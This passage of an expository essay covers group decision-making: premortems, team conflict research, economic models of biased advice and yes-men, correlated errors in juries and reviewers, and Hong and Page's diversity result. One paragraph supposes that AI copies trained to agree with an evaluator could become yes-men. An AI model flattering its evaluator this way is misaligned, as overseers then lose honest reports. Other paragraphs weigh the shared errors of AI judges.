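Nemeth also objects to the competitive red teams that Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie recommend, because their members are still playing a role. Role-playing matters less when a red team can run a test. Hackers who break into a company's network have shown that it has a weakness, whether or not they believed so beforehand. A red team that only writes memos depends much more on persuading its readers. It becomes a formality when it starts work after the decision, when it reports to the people whose plan it is criticizing, or when readers discount its memos because disagreeing is its job.

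### Premortems

In a premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein popularized in a 2007 article, the leader asks the team to imagine that they carried out their plan and it failed badly. Each member spends a few minutes writing down reasons for the failure. The leader then takes one reason from each person in turn until the lists run out, and the team uses them to revise the plan. Unlike appointing a single critic, a premortem requires everyone to find fault, so a member with a real doubt can raise it without looking disloyal.

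Supporters of the premortem often cite a 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, who found that people explained an event at greater length when they treated it as certain than when they treated it as only possible. Klein and two colleagues reported in 2010 that a premortem lowered people's confidence in a plan more than listing its pros and cons did. Like Nemeth's experiments, these studies measured what people thought, so they did not show that plans revised after a premortem succeed more often.

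A premortem becomes a formality when members name risks that would fit any project, such as poor communication, and nobody changes the plan. Shortening the exercise makes this more likely. The Decision Lab, a consultancy, recommends ten-minute premortems and five-minute red teaming in its guide *Guiding Effective Group Decision-Making Strategies*. Ten minutes may be enough to list worries, but it leaves little time to act on them.

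### Independent first judgements

The simplest arrangement is for members to write down their answers before anyone speaks. Collins's *Group decision making* describes a 1938 study by Thorndike in which people answered questions alone and then in groups. The groups gave the right answer 79 per cent of the time when most members had been right alone, and 44 per cent of the time when most had been wrong. Discussion can thus turn a wrong initial majority right (correction) or a right one wrong (collapse).

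Majority voting without discussion would have been right on 62 per cent of the questions. Out of every 100 questions, the groups lost about 13 right answers through collapse (21 per cent of 62) and gained about 17 through correction (44 per cent of 38), so discussion raised their score only to 66 per cent. The written answers are useful partly because they help a chair notice a collapse. A chair who sees that five of eight members began with a different answer can ask what changed their minds.

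The three members of the committee choosing between candidates A and B need to write down their facts as well as their votes. If they only voted, all three would write "B" and might see no reason to go on talking. PsyBlog's *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively* reports that people are more likely to mention facts that only they know if someone asks them beforehand to recall relevant information. Milder interventions have mostly failed. Greitemeyer and colleagues list several that did not reduce the dominance of facts that all members share, including warning members that their information differs, holding them accountable for the decision, and telling them to collect all the information before stating preferences.

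Collecting members' first judgements becomes a formality when they already know what the leader wants, or when someone counts the votes without asking the minority for its reasons.

### The cost of conflict in working teams

Most of these experiments used strangers who would never have to work together again. Researchers have also run many studies of colleagues, who do have to keep working together, to test whether teams that report more conflict perform worse. They distinguish task conflict, which is disagreement about the content and goals of the work, from relationship conflict, which is personal friction. They also measure process conflict, over how to organize the work, and status conflict, over members' rank.

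Yuan, Yin and Sun (2025), in *The paradox of team conflict revisited*, combined 268 samples of teams in a meta-analysis that appeared in print in 2026. All four types of conflict went with worse performance:

| Type of conflict | Average correlation with performance |
|---|---|
| Task | −0.09 |
| Relationship | −0.28 |
| Process | −0.33 |
| Status | −0.38 |

The figure for task conflict is small, and earlier estimates varied, from −0.23 in a 2003 meta-analysis to −0.01 in a 2012 one. It also differs widely between settings. Yuan and colleagues estimate that 80 per cent of the true correlations lie between −0.48 and 0.30, so some teams probably benefit from arguing about their work. Task conflict was more harmful in samples where it tended to accompany relationship conflict, perhaps because members took criticism of their ideas personally. It was also more harmful in larger teams and in production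 and service work. Task conflict showed no significant average benefit on any measure of performance, including decision quality.

These results can be reconciled with those of Schulz-Hardt and colleagues because the two lines of research measured different things. Schulz-Hardt's team recorded whether members held different opinions before a meeting. Yuan and colleagues included only studies in which members reported how much conflict they had experienced, and a group that discusses different opinions calmly may report very little conflict. Results also varied with the wording of the questionnaire, and were more favourable for task conflict in studies that asked about debates and discussions than in those that asked about conflicts and disagreements.

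Causation is also uncertain, because teams that are doing badly have more to argue about. The link between task conflict and poor performance was stronger when researchers measured both at the same time, and when members rated their own performance. These correlations suggest that a manager should not stir up conflict in the hope of better decisions, particularly in a team whose members already dislike one another, but they don't show that a board should avoid disagreement.

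### Knowledge that nobody has

In every hidden-profile experiment the group can find the best option, because the experimenters have divided all the necessary facts among its members. Arranged dissent can bring out such facts, along with doubts that members have kept to themselves. A premortem might help the hospital committee in the same way. If its eight electrical engineers imagined that the generators had failed in a storm, they might well remember that basements flood, which they all know but had no professional reason to consider. But they would not know how high the water would rise at their site unless one of them had seen the flood map.

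## Formal models of agreement and dissent in organizations, 1982 to 2013

In the hidden-profile experiments, the experimenters gave participants the facts and no reason to conceal them, but in a working organization somebody has to find the flood map and then want to show it to the others. Economists study such choices with formal models that specify what each person knows, wants and can do. They then look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody would gain by changing only his or her own. Such a model can show whether a particular motive would be enough to make advisers hide bad news, but not how often they hide it.

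### An adviser who wants slightly more

Suppose the hospital committee asks an engineer how high to build a platform for its generators. The committee considers every height from 0 to 100 cm equally likely to be right. The engineer knows the right height but would prefer a platform 5 cm higher, perhaps because people would blame her for a flood and she does not pay for the concrete. She cannot prove her figure, and she faces no penalty for giving a false one. Economists call such communication cheap talk.

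Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out what an adviser like the engineer would reveal. If the committee took her figures literally, she would add 5 cm. If it then subtracted 5 cm, she would add 10, so the committee can never rely on a precise figure. In equilibrium, she reports only which of several ranges contains the right height. The committee can rely on that report, and it builds to the middle of the range.

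When the right height lies exactly on the boundary between two ranges, the engineer must be equally happy to name either, or she would misreport heights close to it. Dean (2017), in the lecture notes *Cheap Talk*, derives from this condition that neighbouring ranges differ in length by four times the bias. Here the higher range is always longer. If b is the bias as a fraction of the whole scale and N is the number of ranges, the shortest range has length 1/N − 2b(N − 1), which must be greater than zero, so 2bN(N − 1) must be less than 1. With a bias of 1/20, N(N − 1) must be less than 10, which allows three ranges (3 × 2 = 6) but not four (4 × 3 = 12). The engineer can say "below 13.3 cm", "13.3 to 46.7 cm" or "above 46.7 cm", and the committee builds to 6.7, 30 or 73.3 cm respectively.

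The same formula gives the results for other biases. The typical error below is the root mean square distance between the platform's height and the height the committee would want if it knew the facts.

| Engineer's bias | Most ranges she can report | Typical error if the committee decides | Error if she decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cm | 1 (no information) | 28.9 cm | 25 cm |
| 10 cm | 2 | 17.6 cm | 10 cm |
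| 5 cm | 3 | 12.6 cm | 5 cm |
| 1 cm | 7 | 5.7 cm | 1 cm |
| 0 | No limit | 0 | 0 |

A small difference in goals therefore keeps a lot of information from reaching the committee. In every row with a bias, the committee would do better to let the engineer choose the height herself. The mistrust hurts her too. Crawford and Sobel showed that, before the adviser learns the facts, both sides prefer the equilibrium with the most ranges.

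If the engineer has no bias, she can give the exact height and the committee can believe her. Dean's example of perfectly aligned interests is a bomb disposal squad. But he also points out that a "babbling" equilibrium always exists, in which the adviser speaks at random and the listener ignores her, so shared goals don't guarantee that anyone listens to honest advice.

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the adviser already has her information. Pei (2015), in *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, made her pay to acquire it, and found that a biased adviser then reports everything she learns but investigates in less detail, because she has no reason to pay for distinctions she would not pass on. Her bias would still leave the committee less informed, but an inquiry would find that she had withheld nothing.

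Even a shared goal may not produce honest advice if the decision-maker is unsure that the adviser shares it. In *Political Correctness*, the two have identical preferences, but the adviser worries that an unpopular recommendation will make her look biased and lead the decision-maker to discount her later advice. She censors herself because she cares about their common goal and wants to be able to keep serving it. One example is a Cold War analyst who favoured better relations with Cuba but did not want to seem soft on communism. Dean Rusk may have had a similar worry before the Bay of Pigs.

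### Paying for agreement

Rewards can produce dishonest reports even when the person receiving the reports wants the truth. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) models a firm that wants a worker to investigate something but has only a manager's judgement of how well he has done it. The manager has her own rough opinion on the matter. A careful investigator will usually come closer to that opinion than someone who guesses, so the firm can encourage effort by rewarding reports that agree with it. But the worker has some idea of what the manager thinks, and he shades his report towards it.

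Prendergast's workers conform without ever adopting the manager's beliefs, and the manager always wants them to report the truth, as Bénabou (2013) points out in *Groupthink*. The firm could ask for anonymous reports, but then it could not reward anyone for doing the work. Prendergast found that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay, accepting less effort in return for more honesty. He also found that the incentive to conform tends to centralize decisions.

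In *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, Ewerhart and Schmitz replied to Prendergast that a firm need not choose between effort and honesty. They designed "integrity contracts," under which the worker both makes the effort and reports truthfully. If they are right, yes-men result from badly designed pay, but such pay is still common enough for Prendergast's argument to matter.

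### Two advocates instead of one investigator

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) models a leader who must choose between two opposite changes and leaving things as they are. For instance, a hospital might expand a clinic, close it or keep it at its present size. Evidence may exist for expansion, for closure, for both or for neither, and finding it takes effort. If evidence turns up on only one side, the leader acts on it. If it turns up on both sides or neither, the leader changes nothing. The leader cannot observe effort, and can only tie rewards to the decision.

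Suppose each search takes effort that the investigator values at $1,000 and has a 40 per cent chance of finding something. The leader has to pay a single neutral investigator a bonus when he makes a change, because a bonus for changing nothing would reward idleness. She earns the bonus 40 per cent of the time if she searches one side and 48 per cent of the time (2 × 0.4 × 0.6) if she searches both, because a second discovery would cancel the first. The second search adds only eight percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $12,500 to make that search worthwhile. At that level, the leader pays $6,000 on average.

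The leader could instead hire one advocate for expansion and another for closure, and pay each a bonus only when her own side wins. Searching raises an advocate's chance of a bonus from zero to 24 per cent (0.4 × 0.6). A bonus of $4,167 is enough to make her search, and the two advocates together cost $2,000 on average, which equals the value of their effort. If each search had at least a 50 per cent chance of success, no bonus would persuade the neutral investigator to carry out both.

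The advocates may have the same private opinion of the clinic, since only their rewards differ. Nemeth's doubts about role-players matter less here, because the advocates produce evidence that the leader can check. An advocate may hide a fact that hurts her case, but her opponent has good reason to look for it. The arrangement works less well when one side's evidence is much harder to find, or when the leader cannot tell good evidence from bad.

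### A subordinate who would have chosen differently

Dissent can also improve a decision without adding any evidence. In *Optimal Dissent in Organizations*, a working paper that led to a 2009 journal article, Landier, Sraer and Thesmar (2005) modelled an organization in which one person chooses a project and another carries it out. The decision-maker has private evidence about which of two projects is right, but she also has a favourite. The implementer cannot see her evidence, and he decides whether to work hard on the project she chooses. A project succeeds only if it is the right one and he works hard on it.

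Suppose a hospital director values a successful new wing at 2 and a successful renovation at 1, but her evidence, which is right 70 per cent of the time, favours renovation. The probability that the implementer works hard on a project equals his confidence that it is the right one, or half that if he dislikes it. If he trusts that her orders follow the evidence, he works hard with probability 0.7 on a project he likes and 0.35 on one he dislikes. Her expected benefit from each order is the probability that the project is right, times the probability that he works hard, times the project's value to her.

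| | Implementer also likes new buildings | Implementer prefers renovation |
|---|---|---|
| She orders the new wing | 0.3 × 0.7 × 2 = 0.42 | 0.3 × 0.35 × 2 = 0.21 |
| She orders the renovation | 0.7 × 0.35 × 1 = 0.245 | 0.7 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.49 |

When the implementer also prefers a new wing, the decision-maker orders one even when her evidence favours renovation. When he prefers renovation, she follows the evidence. The like-minded implementer knows that she would order a new wing whatever she had found, so he learns nothing from the order, and his confidence that the new wing is the right project falls to 50 per cent. If each project is right half the time, the like-minded pair succeed in 25 per cent of cases and the mismatched pair in about 37 per cent.

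The mismatched implementer influences the director without having to voice an objection, because she expects him to drag his feet. Landier and his co-authors call this "passive resistance". He also puts less effort into orders he dislikes, even when they are right, so the authors recommend dissent mainly where the decision-maker knows much more than the people below her. They argue that a neutral civil service suits politicians with special knowledge of what the public wants. Where politicians know no more than the agency, as with the chance of a terrorist attack, a like-minded agency will work harder. A like-minded organization also does best when the status quo is almost always right.

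Company data fit the idea but do not test it well. *Bottom-up Corporate Governance* (Landier, Sauvagnat and colleagues, 2013) reported that firms with a smaller share of independent executives had lower profits and gave shareholders lower returns after large acquisitions. The 2005 paper, which describes early results from this research, counted executives as independent if the company had appointed them before its chief executive. It acknowledged other possible explanations, such as that senior executives might be more willing to alert the board to misconduct.

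### Beliefs that nobody tests

People who want the same thing can still disagree about how to get it. *Culture Clash* (Van den Steen, 2010) examines what a firm gains and loses when its members share beliefs and values. Such a firm benefits because its managers delegate more and monitor less, trusting others to choose as they would. Its members also communicate more, coordinate faster, put more effort into carrying out decisions, and spend less time trying to influence one another.

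When members agree, the group experiments less and collects less information. A member who expects a test to prove her right has a reason to run it while a colleague still disagrees with her. Once everybody agrees, the test looks like a waste of money. The group can then talk freely and often without learning anything, because nobody has gathered the facts that would change the discussion. The eight electrical engineers on the hospital committee would not order a flood survey, even though none of them would be hiding anything.

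Firms may become homogeneous without noticing the harm it does. In *On the Origin of Shared Beliefs (and Corporate Culture)*, Van den Steen models people who prefer colleagues with the same assumptions because they expect those colleagues to "do the right thing". Learning together also makes their beliefs more alike. He concludes that, from an outsider's perspective, firms on average invest too much in homogeneity. That judgement depends on the outsider's view of the evidence, which the members would dispute.

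Shared beliefs can also produce pressure to conform. In *Birds of a Feather*, Li and Van den Steen (2020) model groups whose members cannot see one another's beliefs and have to infer them from behaviour. This can lead members to enforce a norm that goes against their own beliefs, so an outsider could mistake enforcement of the norm for belief in it.

### Denial among people with a common fate

In Bénabou's basic model, members have the same goal, role and news, and nobody presses anyone to agree. Each decides whether to put effort into a joint project, and what he gains or loses depends on both his own effort and his colleagues'. Members enjoy looking forward to success and dread failure. When bad news arrives, a member can accept it and stop, or explain it away and carry on. Denial feels better for a while, but it leads him to work on a project he should have abandoned.

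Suppose effort takes 0.2 from a member's payoff and yields a gain of 1 if the news is good or a loss of 1 if it is bad, and that members expect good news 90 per cent of the time. Each member's own effort accounts for 40 per cent of his result and his colleagues' effort for 60 per cent. He gives anticipation half as much weight as the result itself, and suppressing the news carries no penalty. In Bénabou's equations, a member who denies bad news then loses 0.8 through false hope, whatever the others do. The comfort he gains is worth 0.7 if his colleagues accept the news and 0.9 if they deny it. Colleagues in denial keep working and cause losses he will share, which makes the truth more painful to face. The same facts can therefore sustain either a group of realists or a group in denial. A person working alone would lose 1.7 in return for comfort worth at most 1, and so would accept the news.

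Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion". It arises only when carrying on after bad news does real harm. When effort still helps, as it does on a losing sports team, colleagues' optimism makes the news less bad and so easier to accept. Denial is also more likely when members' fortunes depend more on one another, and Bénabou uses that dependence as his measure of cohesion. It differs from goal coherence, because people can want the same outcome even if their savings or jobs don't depend on it. In a hierarchy, denial tends to spread downwards, because workers can lose their jobs through a manager's delusions but their own delusions do the manager little harm.

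Bénabou supports the model mostly with case studies, and acknowledges that no formal study had measured such motivated thinking across a whole firm or market. Enron's employees had on average 58 per cent of their pension portfolios in the company's stock, and most never sold, although they could have at nearly any point. He also cites a study by Cheng and colleagues, which found that managers who packaged mortgages into securities were more likely to buy a house at the peak of the bubble than property lawyers or analysts of unrelated companies were. This suggests that the managers believed what they told their clients, but it does not show that they got the belief from one another.

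Denial that spreads from member to member is a form of social conformity. A secret vote would reveal it only if held before the denial had set in, because afterwards members sincerely support the plan. They may then all want to silence a colleague who brings the bad news back. Bénabou argues that organizations should therefore protect dissenters in advance, because members have less to gain from ignoring bad news if they know it is likely to resurface.

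### Differences in goals, beliefs, information and rewards

Whether agreement helps in these models depends largely on what the members agree about.

| Model | What differs between members | Result | Motive it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawford and Sobel | Goals and information | Closer goals allow more detailed advice | Each side's preferred outcome |
| Prendergast | Rewards and information | The worker shades his report towards the manager's view | Pay |
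| Dewatripont and Tirole | Rewards | Opposed advocates search both sides more cheaply | Costly effort, and pay or career rewards for winning |
| Landier, Sraer and Thesmar | Preferred projects and information | The decision-maker follows evidence against her taste | Personal benefits, and effort the implementer can withhold |
| Van den Steen | Beliefs | Agreement eases delegation but reduces testing | Confidence in one's own view |
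| Bénabou | Nothing, in the basic model | Members who share a fate can sustain one another's denial | Hope and dread |

Copies of an AI model have no salaries or careers, so they may lack the motives that turn Prendergast's workers into yes-men and make bonuses necessary for advocates. Training that rewards agreement with an evaluator could still produce similar yes-men. A copy that does not mind the work could search both sides of a question without a bonus, so using opposed advocates might save nothing. Opposed advocates would still help if a neutral copy tended to stop at the first evidence it found.

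If copies worked equally hard on every order, a biased decision-maker would have no reason to fear their reluctance, and Landier and his co-authors' mechanism would disappear. The denial in Bénabou's model would disappear if copies had nothing like hope or dread, since it requires members to care about how the future looks before it arrives. He gets a similar result without those feelings, but only by assuming that people prefer to learn their fate later.

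Crawford and Sobel's results and Van den Steen's depend least on pay or careers. Copies of one decision-maker that wanted the same outcome, and knew it, could trust one another to report honestly. If they also began with the same beliefs, they would have little reason to put effort into a test that they all expected to pass.

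## The arithmetic of shared errors

The economists' models explain why members might not look for bad news, or might not pass it on. But even if every member works hard, reports honestly and votes without hearing the others, the group's gain in reliability over a single member depends on how often members are wrong about the same cases.

### Condorcet's jury

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, studied groups that choose between two options by majority vote. He assumed that every member has the same probability, above one half, of being right, and that members are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these assumptions, a larger group of odd size is more likely to be right than a smaller one, and the probability that the majority is right approaches one as the group grows. This is because the share of correct votes in a very large group settles close to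 each member's probability of being right, which is more than half.

Eleven independent judges who are each right 80 per cent of the time produce a correct majority 98.8 per cent of the time. The majority is wrong only when at least six of them err on the same case, which rarely happens by chance.

Now suppose that on half of the cases all eleven judges rely on the same expert report and share a single judgement, which is right 80 per cent of the time. On those cases the eleven votes are worth no more than one. The majority is still right 98.8 per cent of the time on the other half, so it is right 89.4 per cent of the time overall. Even with a thousand such judges, the majority would be right only 90 per cent of the time.

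Even with a secret ballot, judges who heard the same witness or learned the same methods tend to err together, as Knight and Leveson's programmers did. *Jury Theorems* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021) explains that if one judge errs, it is more likely that the witness was misleading, and therefore more likely that the others erred too.

### The effective number of judges

Error correlation, written ρ (rho), is the degree to which members err on the same cases. It is 0 when their errors are unrelated and 1 when they always coincide. When a group averages its members' estimates, ρ determines how many independent judges would be as accurate as the group.

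Suppose engineers estimate how high floodwater would rise at the hospital, each with a typical error of 20 cm. The variance of each estimate, which is the square of that error, is 400. If ρ is 0.6, we can treat 60 per cent of the variance (240) as an error common to all the engineers, perhaps from the same outdated rainfall table, and the other 160 as each engineer's own. Averaging 100 estimates divides the individual part by 100, to 1.6, but leaves the shared part at 240. The average still has a typical error of 15.5 cm, compared with 2 cm if the 100 estimates were independent.

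In general, if each of n estimates has variance σ², their average has variance σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]. The average of k independent estimates has variance σ²/k. Setting the two equal and solving for k gives the effective number of judges:

k = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As n grows, k approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it.

| Error correlation | 3 judges | 10 judges | 100 judges | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
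| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.05 | 2.7 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Even a correlation of 0.05 between members' errors, which would be hard to notice in a small committee, makes a panel of 100 only as accurate as a much smaller panel of independent members. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, called the upper limits imposed by such dependence "remarkably low".

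The formula leaves out any error that everyone makes in the same direction every time. If the engineers always estimate 30 cm too low, their average will also be 30 cm too low, even if their remaining errors are unrelated. In *Leveraging Diversity*, the social scientist Scott Page gives a fuller expression for the expected squared error of an average. It is the sum of the squared common bias, the variance divided by n, and the covariance (ρσ² here) multiplied by (n − 1)/n, so adding judges reduces only the part of the error that they do not share.

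### Why the pattern of errors matters

The effective number applies to averages and can mislead about votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.56 among three leading AI models and warns that the effective number does not predict how often a majority will be right. Two panels can have equally accurate members and the same average correlation but differ greatly in reliability. In each row below, eleven judges are individually right 80 per cent of the time.

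| How the judges' errors arise | Average ρ | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0 | 98.8% |
| On half of the cases, all share one judgement | 0.5 | 89.4% |
| Ten judges each copy the eleventh half of the time | 0.30 | 83.3% |
| On two-thirds of the cases all are right; on the rest, each has a 40% chance | 0.5 | 74.9% |

The last panel does worse than a single judge. A third of its cases mislead most people. On those cases each judge has a 40 per cent chance of being right, but a majority vote has only about a 25 per cent chance. Adding judges lowers that chance further, and a very large panel would be right only on the easy two-thirds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of the jury theorem that allows for misleading cases. In that version even a huge group is only "as good as the facts", but larger groups still do better than smaller ones if misleading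 cases are no more common than equally helpful ones.

The third row is an example of social conformity, adapted from a standard model in which members copy an opinion leader. If the ten followers voted before hearing the eleventh judge, the panel's reliability would return to 98.8 per cent. Voting early would not help the panel in the last row, whose members already judge each case separately. A group could not tell from a measured correlation alone which of the two problems it has, or which remedy to use.

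### Flaws that no reviewer sees

Reviewing a plan differs from voting on it because one reviewer who finds a flaw may be enough to get it fixed. If five reviewers each miss 20 per cent of flaws, independently of one another, the share that all five miss is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03 per cent.

Now suppose that the reviewers' common training makes 10 per cent of flaws invisible to all of them. To keep the comparison fair, each reviewer still misses 20 per cent of flaws in total, and so misses one in nine of the visible ones.

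| Reviewers | Flaws missed by all, if independent | Flaws missed by all, if 10% are invisible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.0% |
| 50 | Almost none | 10.0% |

The five reviewers who share a blind spot let through about 300 times as many flaws as the five independent ones, although each reviewer is just as good. However many similar reviewers the hospital adds, at least 10 per cent of flaws will still get through. Kohli (2026) reports a comparable result for AI models in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. All nine models were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

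The hospital could not detect the problem from the reviewers' own records. If it compared their lists, it would find that each reviewer had missed about one in nine of the flaws that the others caught. It might then calculate that the five reviewers together missed about two flaws in 100,000, when they really missed one in ten.

A weak reviewer with different training can therefore help more than another strong one of the same kind. Suppose the hospital adds a hydrologist who misses half of all flaws, but whose chance of missing a flaw does not depend on whether the engineers can see it. The share of flaws that everyone misses falls from 10 to 5 per cent. A sixth engineer, who misses only 20 per cent of flaws, would make almost no difference.

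### The error of an average and the spread of its members

The hydrologist helped by disagreeing with the engineers in the right places. For groups that average numerical estimates, a simple identity relates disagreement to accuracy. Krogh and Vedelsby (1995), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived it for neural networks, programs that learn from examples. Page later called it the diversity prediction theorem:

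squared error of the group's average = average squared error of the members − spread of their estimates

The spread is the average squared difference between the members' estimates and the group average. To derive the identity, we write each member's error as the difference between the member's estimate and the group average, plus the difference between the group average and the truth. When we square this sum and average it over the members, the cross terms cancel because differences from an average add up to zero. The members' average squared error therefore equals the spread plus the group's squared error.

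Suppose three people guess 44, 52 and 60 when the true value is 50. Their average is 52, so the group's squared error is 4. The members' squared errors are 36, 4 and 100, which average 46.67. The guesses lie 8, 0 and 8 from the group average, so their spread, the average of those squared distances, is 42.67. The group's squared error equals the members' average squared error minus the spread (46.67 − 42.67 = 4). The table compares this group with two others.

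| Guesses (true value 50) | Group average | Members' average squared error | Spread | Group's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44, 52, 60 | 52 | 46.67 | 42.67 | 4 |
| 52, 56, 60 | 56 | 46.67 | 10.67 | 36 |
| 44, 52, 90 | 62 | 546.67 | 402.67 | 144 |

In the second group, a guess of 56 replaces the guess of 44. Both are 6 away from the truth, so the members are as accurate as before, but now they all err in the same direction. The spread falls by 32 and the group's squared error rises by 32. When individual accuracy is fixed, any increase in spread reduces the group's squared error by the same amount.

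In the third group, a guess of 90 replaces the original guess of 60. The spread grows more than ninefold, but the group's squared error grows 36-fold because the new guess is so inaccurate. The identity still holds, but it does not show that diversity helps regardless of accuracy, because changing one guess can alter both terms on the right-hand side. Krogh and Vedelsby wrote that more disagreement improves the result if it is achieved "while not increasing individual generalization errors".

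They also tried giving up some accuracy for more disagreement. They trained five networks on 200 examples but held back a different 40 from each, so that the networks would learn different things, though each had less to learn from. On average the group did about as well as when every network saw all 200 examples, so the gain in diversity roughly offset the loss of accuracy. Other set-ups gave better or worse results. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, extend the identity to many other measures of error and likewise conclude that designers should balance diversity against accuracy instead of maximizing diversity. They found no such simple subtraction for majority votes, where the effect of diversity depends on the case.

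*Wisdom of crowds* (2020) points out that the identity guarantees only that a group's squared error is no larger than its members' average squared error. A group can still do worse than its best members. In the third group, for example, the average of 62 is further from the truth than two of the three guesses. The crowd does much better in Page's best-known illustration, which uses data collected by the scientist Francis Galton. When visitors to a fair guessed the weight of an ox, their average squared error was 2,956.0 and the spread was 2,955.4, leaving a squared error of 0.6 for the crowd. The visitors' errors happened to fall almost evenly on both sides of the true weight, which nobody could have known before weighing the ox.

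A group can calculate the spread of its guesses without knowing the truth, and that spread sets a minimum for its members' average squared error. Guesses of 44, 52 and 60 cannot all be nearly right. Three guesses of 52 have no spread, whether they are accurate or badly wrong.

### One approval or all of them

The review example counted only the flaws that reviewers missed, but reviewers also object to sound plans. If each of five independent reviewers rejects 10 per cent of sound plans and any one of them can block a plan, together they block 41 per cent of the sound ones.

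Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, analysed this trade-off for two reviewers. In their hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if both approve. In their polyarchy, a project that one reviewer rejects goes to the other, and either can accept it. If each reviewer independently approves a project with probability p, a hierarchy accepts it with probability p² and a polyarchy with probability 1 − (1 − p)². The polyarchy therefore accepts more good projects and more bad ones.

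In a hypothetical example, reviewers assess 100 good plans and 100 bad ones, and approve 70 per cent of the good plans and 10 per cent of the bad. Each good plan that goes ahead gains 1.

| Rule | Good plans accepted | Bad plans accepted | Net gain if a bad plan costs 1 | Net gain if a bad plan costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 70 | 10 | 60 | 20 |
| Both must approve | 49 | 1 | 48 | 44 |
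| Either may approve | 91 | 19 | 72 | −4 |

The two-reviewer rules differ only when one reviewer votes for a plan and the other votes against it. Here, that happens with 42 good plans and 18 bad ones. Accepting these plans is worthwhile if the harm from a bad plan is less than 42/18, or about 2.3, times the benefit of a good one. A hospital could let either reviewer approve artwork for its lobby, but it should probably require both to approve the position of its generators.

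These figures assume that reviewers keep the same standards whatever the rule, but Sah and Stiglitz also modelled reviewers who adjust them. In a polyarchy, each reviewer knows that some plans have already been rejected elsewhere and that nobody will check an approval, so each sets a higher bar than reviewers in a hierarchy do. The polyarchy may then no longer accept more bad plans than the hierarchy.

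Shared errors weaken the protection of a second approval. If the two reviewers' verdicts on plans of the same quality have a correlation of 0.5, the rule that both must approve lets through 5.5 bad plans in 100 instead of 1. If their verdicts always coincide, both rules give the same result as a single reviewer.

In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), Sah and Stiglitz went on to study committees that choose how many approvals to require. With five independent reviewers of the same quality, requiring three approvals would accept 84 of the 100 good plans and about one of the bad ones. That is far better than having two reviewers and requiring both to approve, though it takes more reviewing. But if five of the bad plans look sound to everyone, all five will pass. Requiring four or five approvals would not stop them, and the committee would reject more of the good plans.

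## Hong and Page's diversity result and the dispute over it, 2004 to 2023

In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), Lu Hong and Scott Page reported that a random group from a large pool of problem solvers can do better than a group of the pool's best individuals. They summed this up as "diversity trumps ability". The claim concerns the search for a solution, unlike the diversity prediction theorem, which concerns averages of numerical estimates.

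Hong and Page's 2004 paper contains a computer simulation and a theorem, which rest on different assumptions. Much of the later dispute comes from treating them as one result.

### The simulation

The simulation places 2,000 points on a ring. Each point represents a possible solution to a problem and has a random value between 0 and 100, which measures the solution's quality. The values are independent, so the points next to a good one are no more likely to be good than any others.

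An agent is a search rule defined by an ordered list of three different step sizes between 1 and 12, so there are 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 possible agents. The agent looks ahead by its first step size and moves there if the value is higher. Whether or not it has moved, it then tries its second step size, then its third, then its first again, and it stops when all three fail from the same point. Its score is the average value of its stopping points over all 2,000 possible starts.

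The agents in a group search in turn, each starting where the previous one stopped. They repeat the cycle until no agent can find a better point.

A ring of 12 points is small enough to search by hand.

| Point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 35 | 50 | 20 | 10 | 45 | 72 | 30 | 64 | 81 | 25 | 58 | 96 |

Agent A has the list (1, 4, 5) and starts at point 1. It moves one step to point 2 because the value there is higher, then four steps to point 6, where the value is higher still. From point 6 its steps lead to points 11, 7 and 10, which all have lower values, so it stops with a value of 72.

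Agent B has the list (3, 2, 6). It could not have moved from point 1, because points 4, 3 and 7 have lower values. But if B takes over from A at point 6, it finds 81 at point 9 and then 96 at point 12, the highest value on the ring. A second copy of A would have stayed at point 6, and so would an agent with the list (5, 1, 4), which checks the same points in a different order.

On the full ring, the agents differ little in ability. In one typical run, the best agent scored 87.3 and the worst 84.3. The ten best agents averaged 87.1 when searching alone, compared with 85.6 for ten random agents, but as groups the best scored 93.2 and the random agents 94.7. These are Hong and Page's averages over 50 runs:

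| Group size and longest step | Best agents | Random agents |
|---|---|---|
| 10 agents, steps up to 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 |
| 20 agents, steps up to 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 |
| 10 agents, steps up to 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 |

The random groups win because they try more of the available steps. A group can get stuck only at a point where every member would stop. If the members' lists contain m different step sizes between them, that point must be higher than m others. A given point on a random ring meets this condition with probability 1/(m + 1).

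In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson, who became the result's best-known critic, repeated the simulation with steps up to 20 and printed the lists from one run. The ten best agents used only ten different step sizes between them, and three of these agents used 6, 10 and 17 in different orders. The ten random agents used 19 different sizes. By the formula, the best group could get stuck at roughly one point in eleven and the random group at roughly one in twenty.

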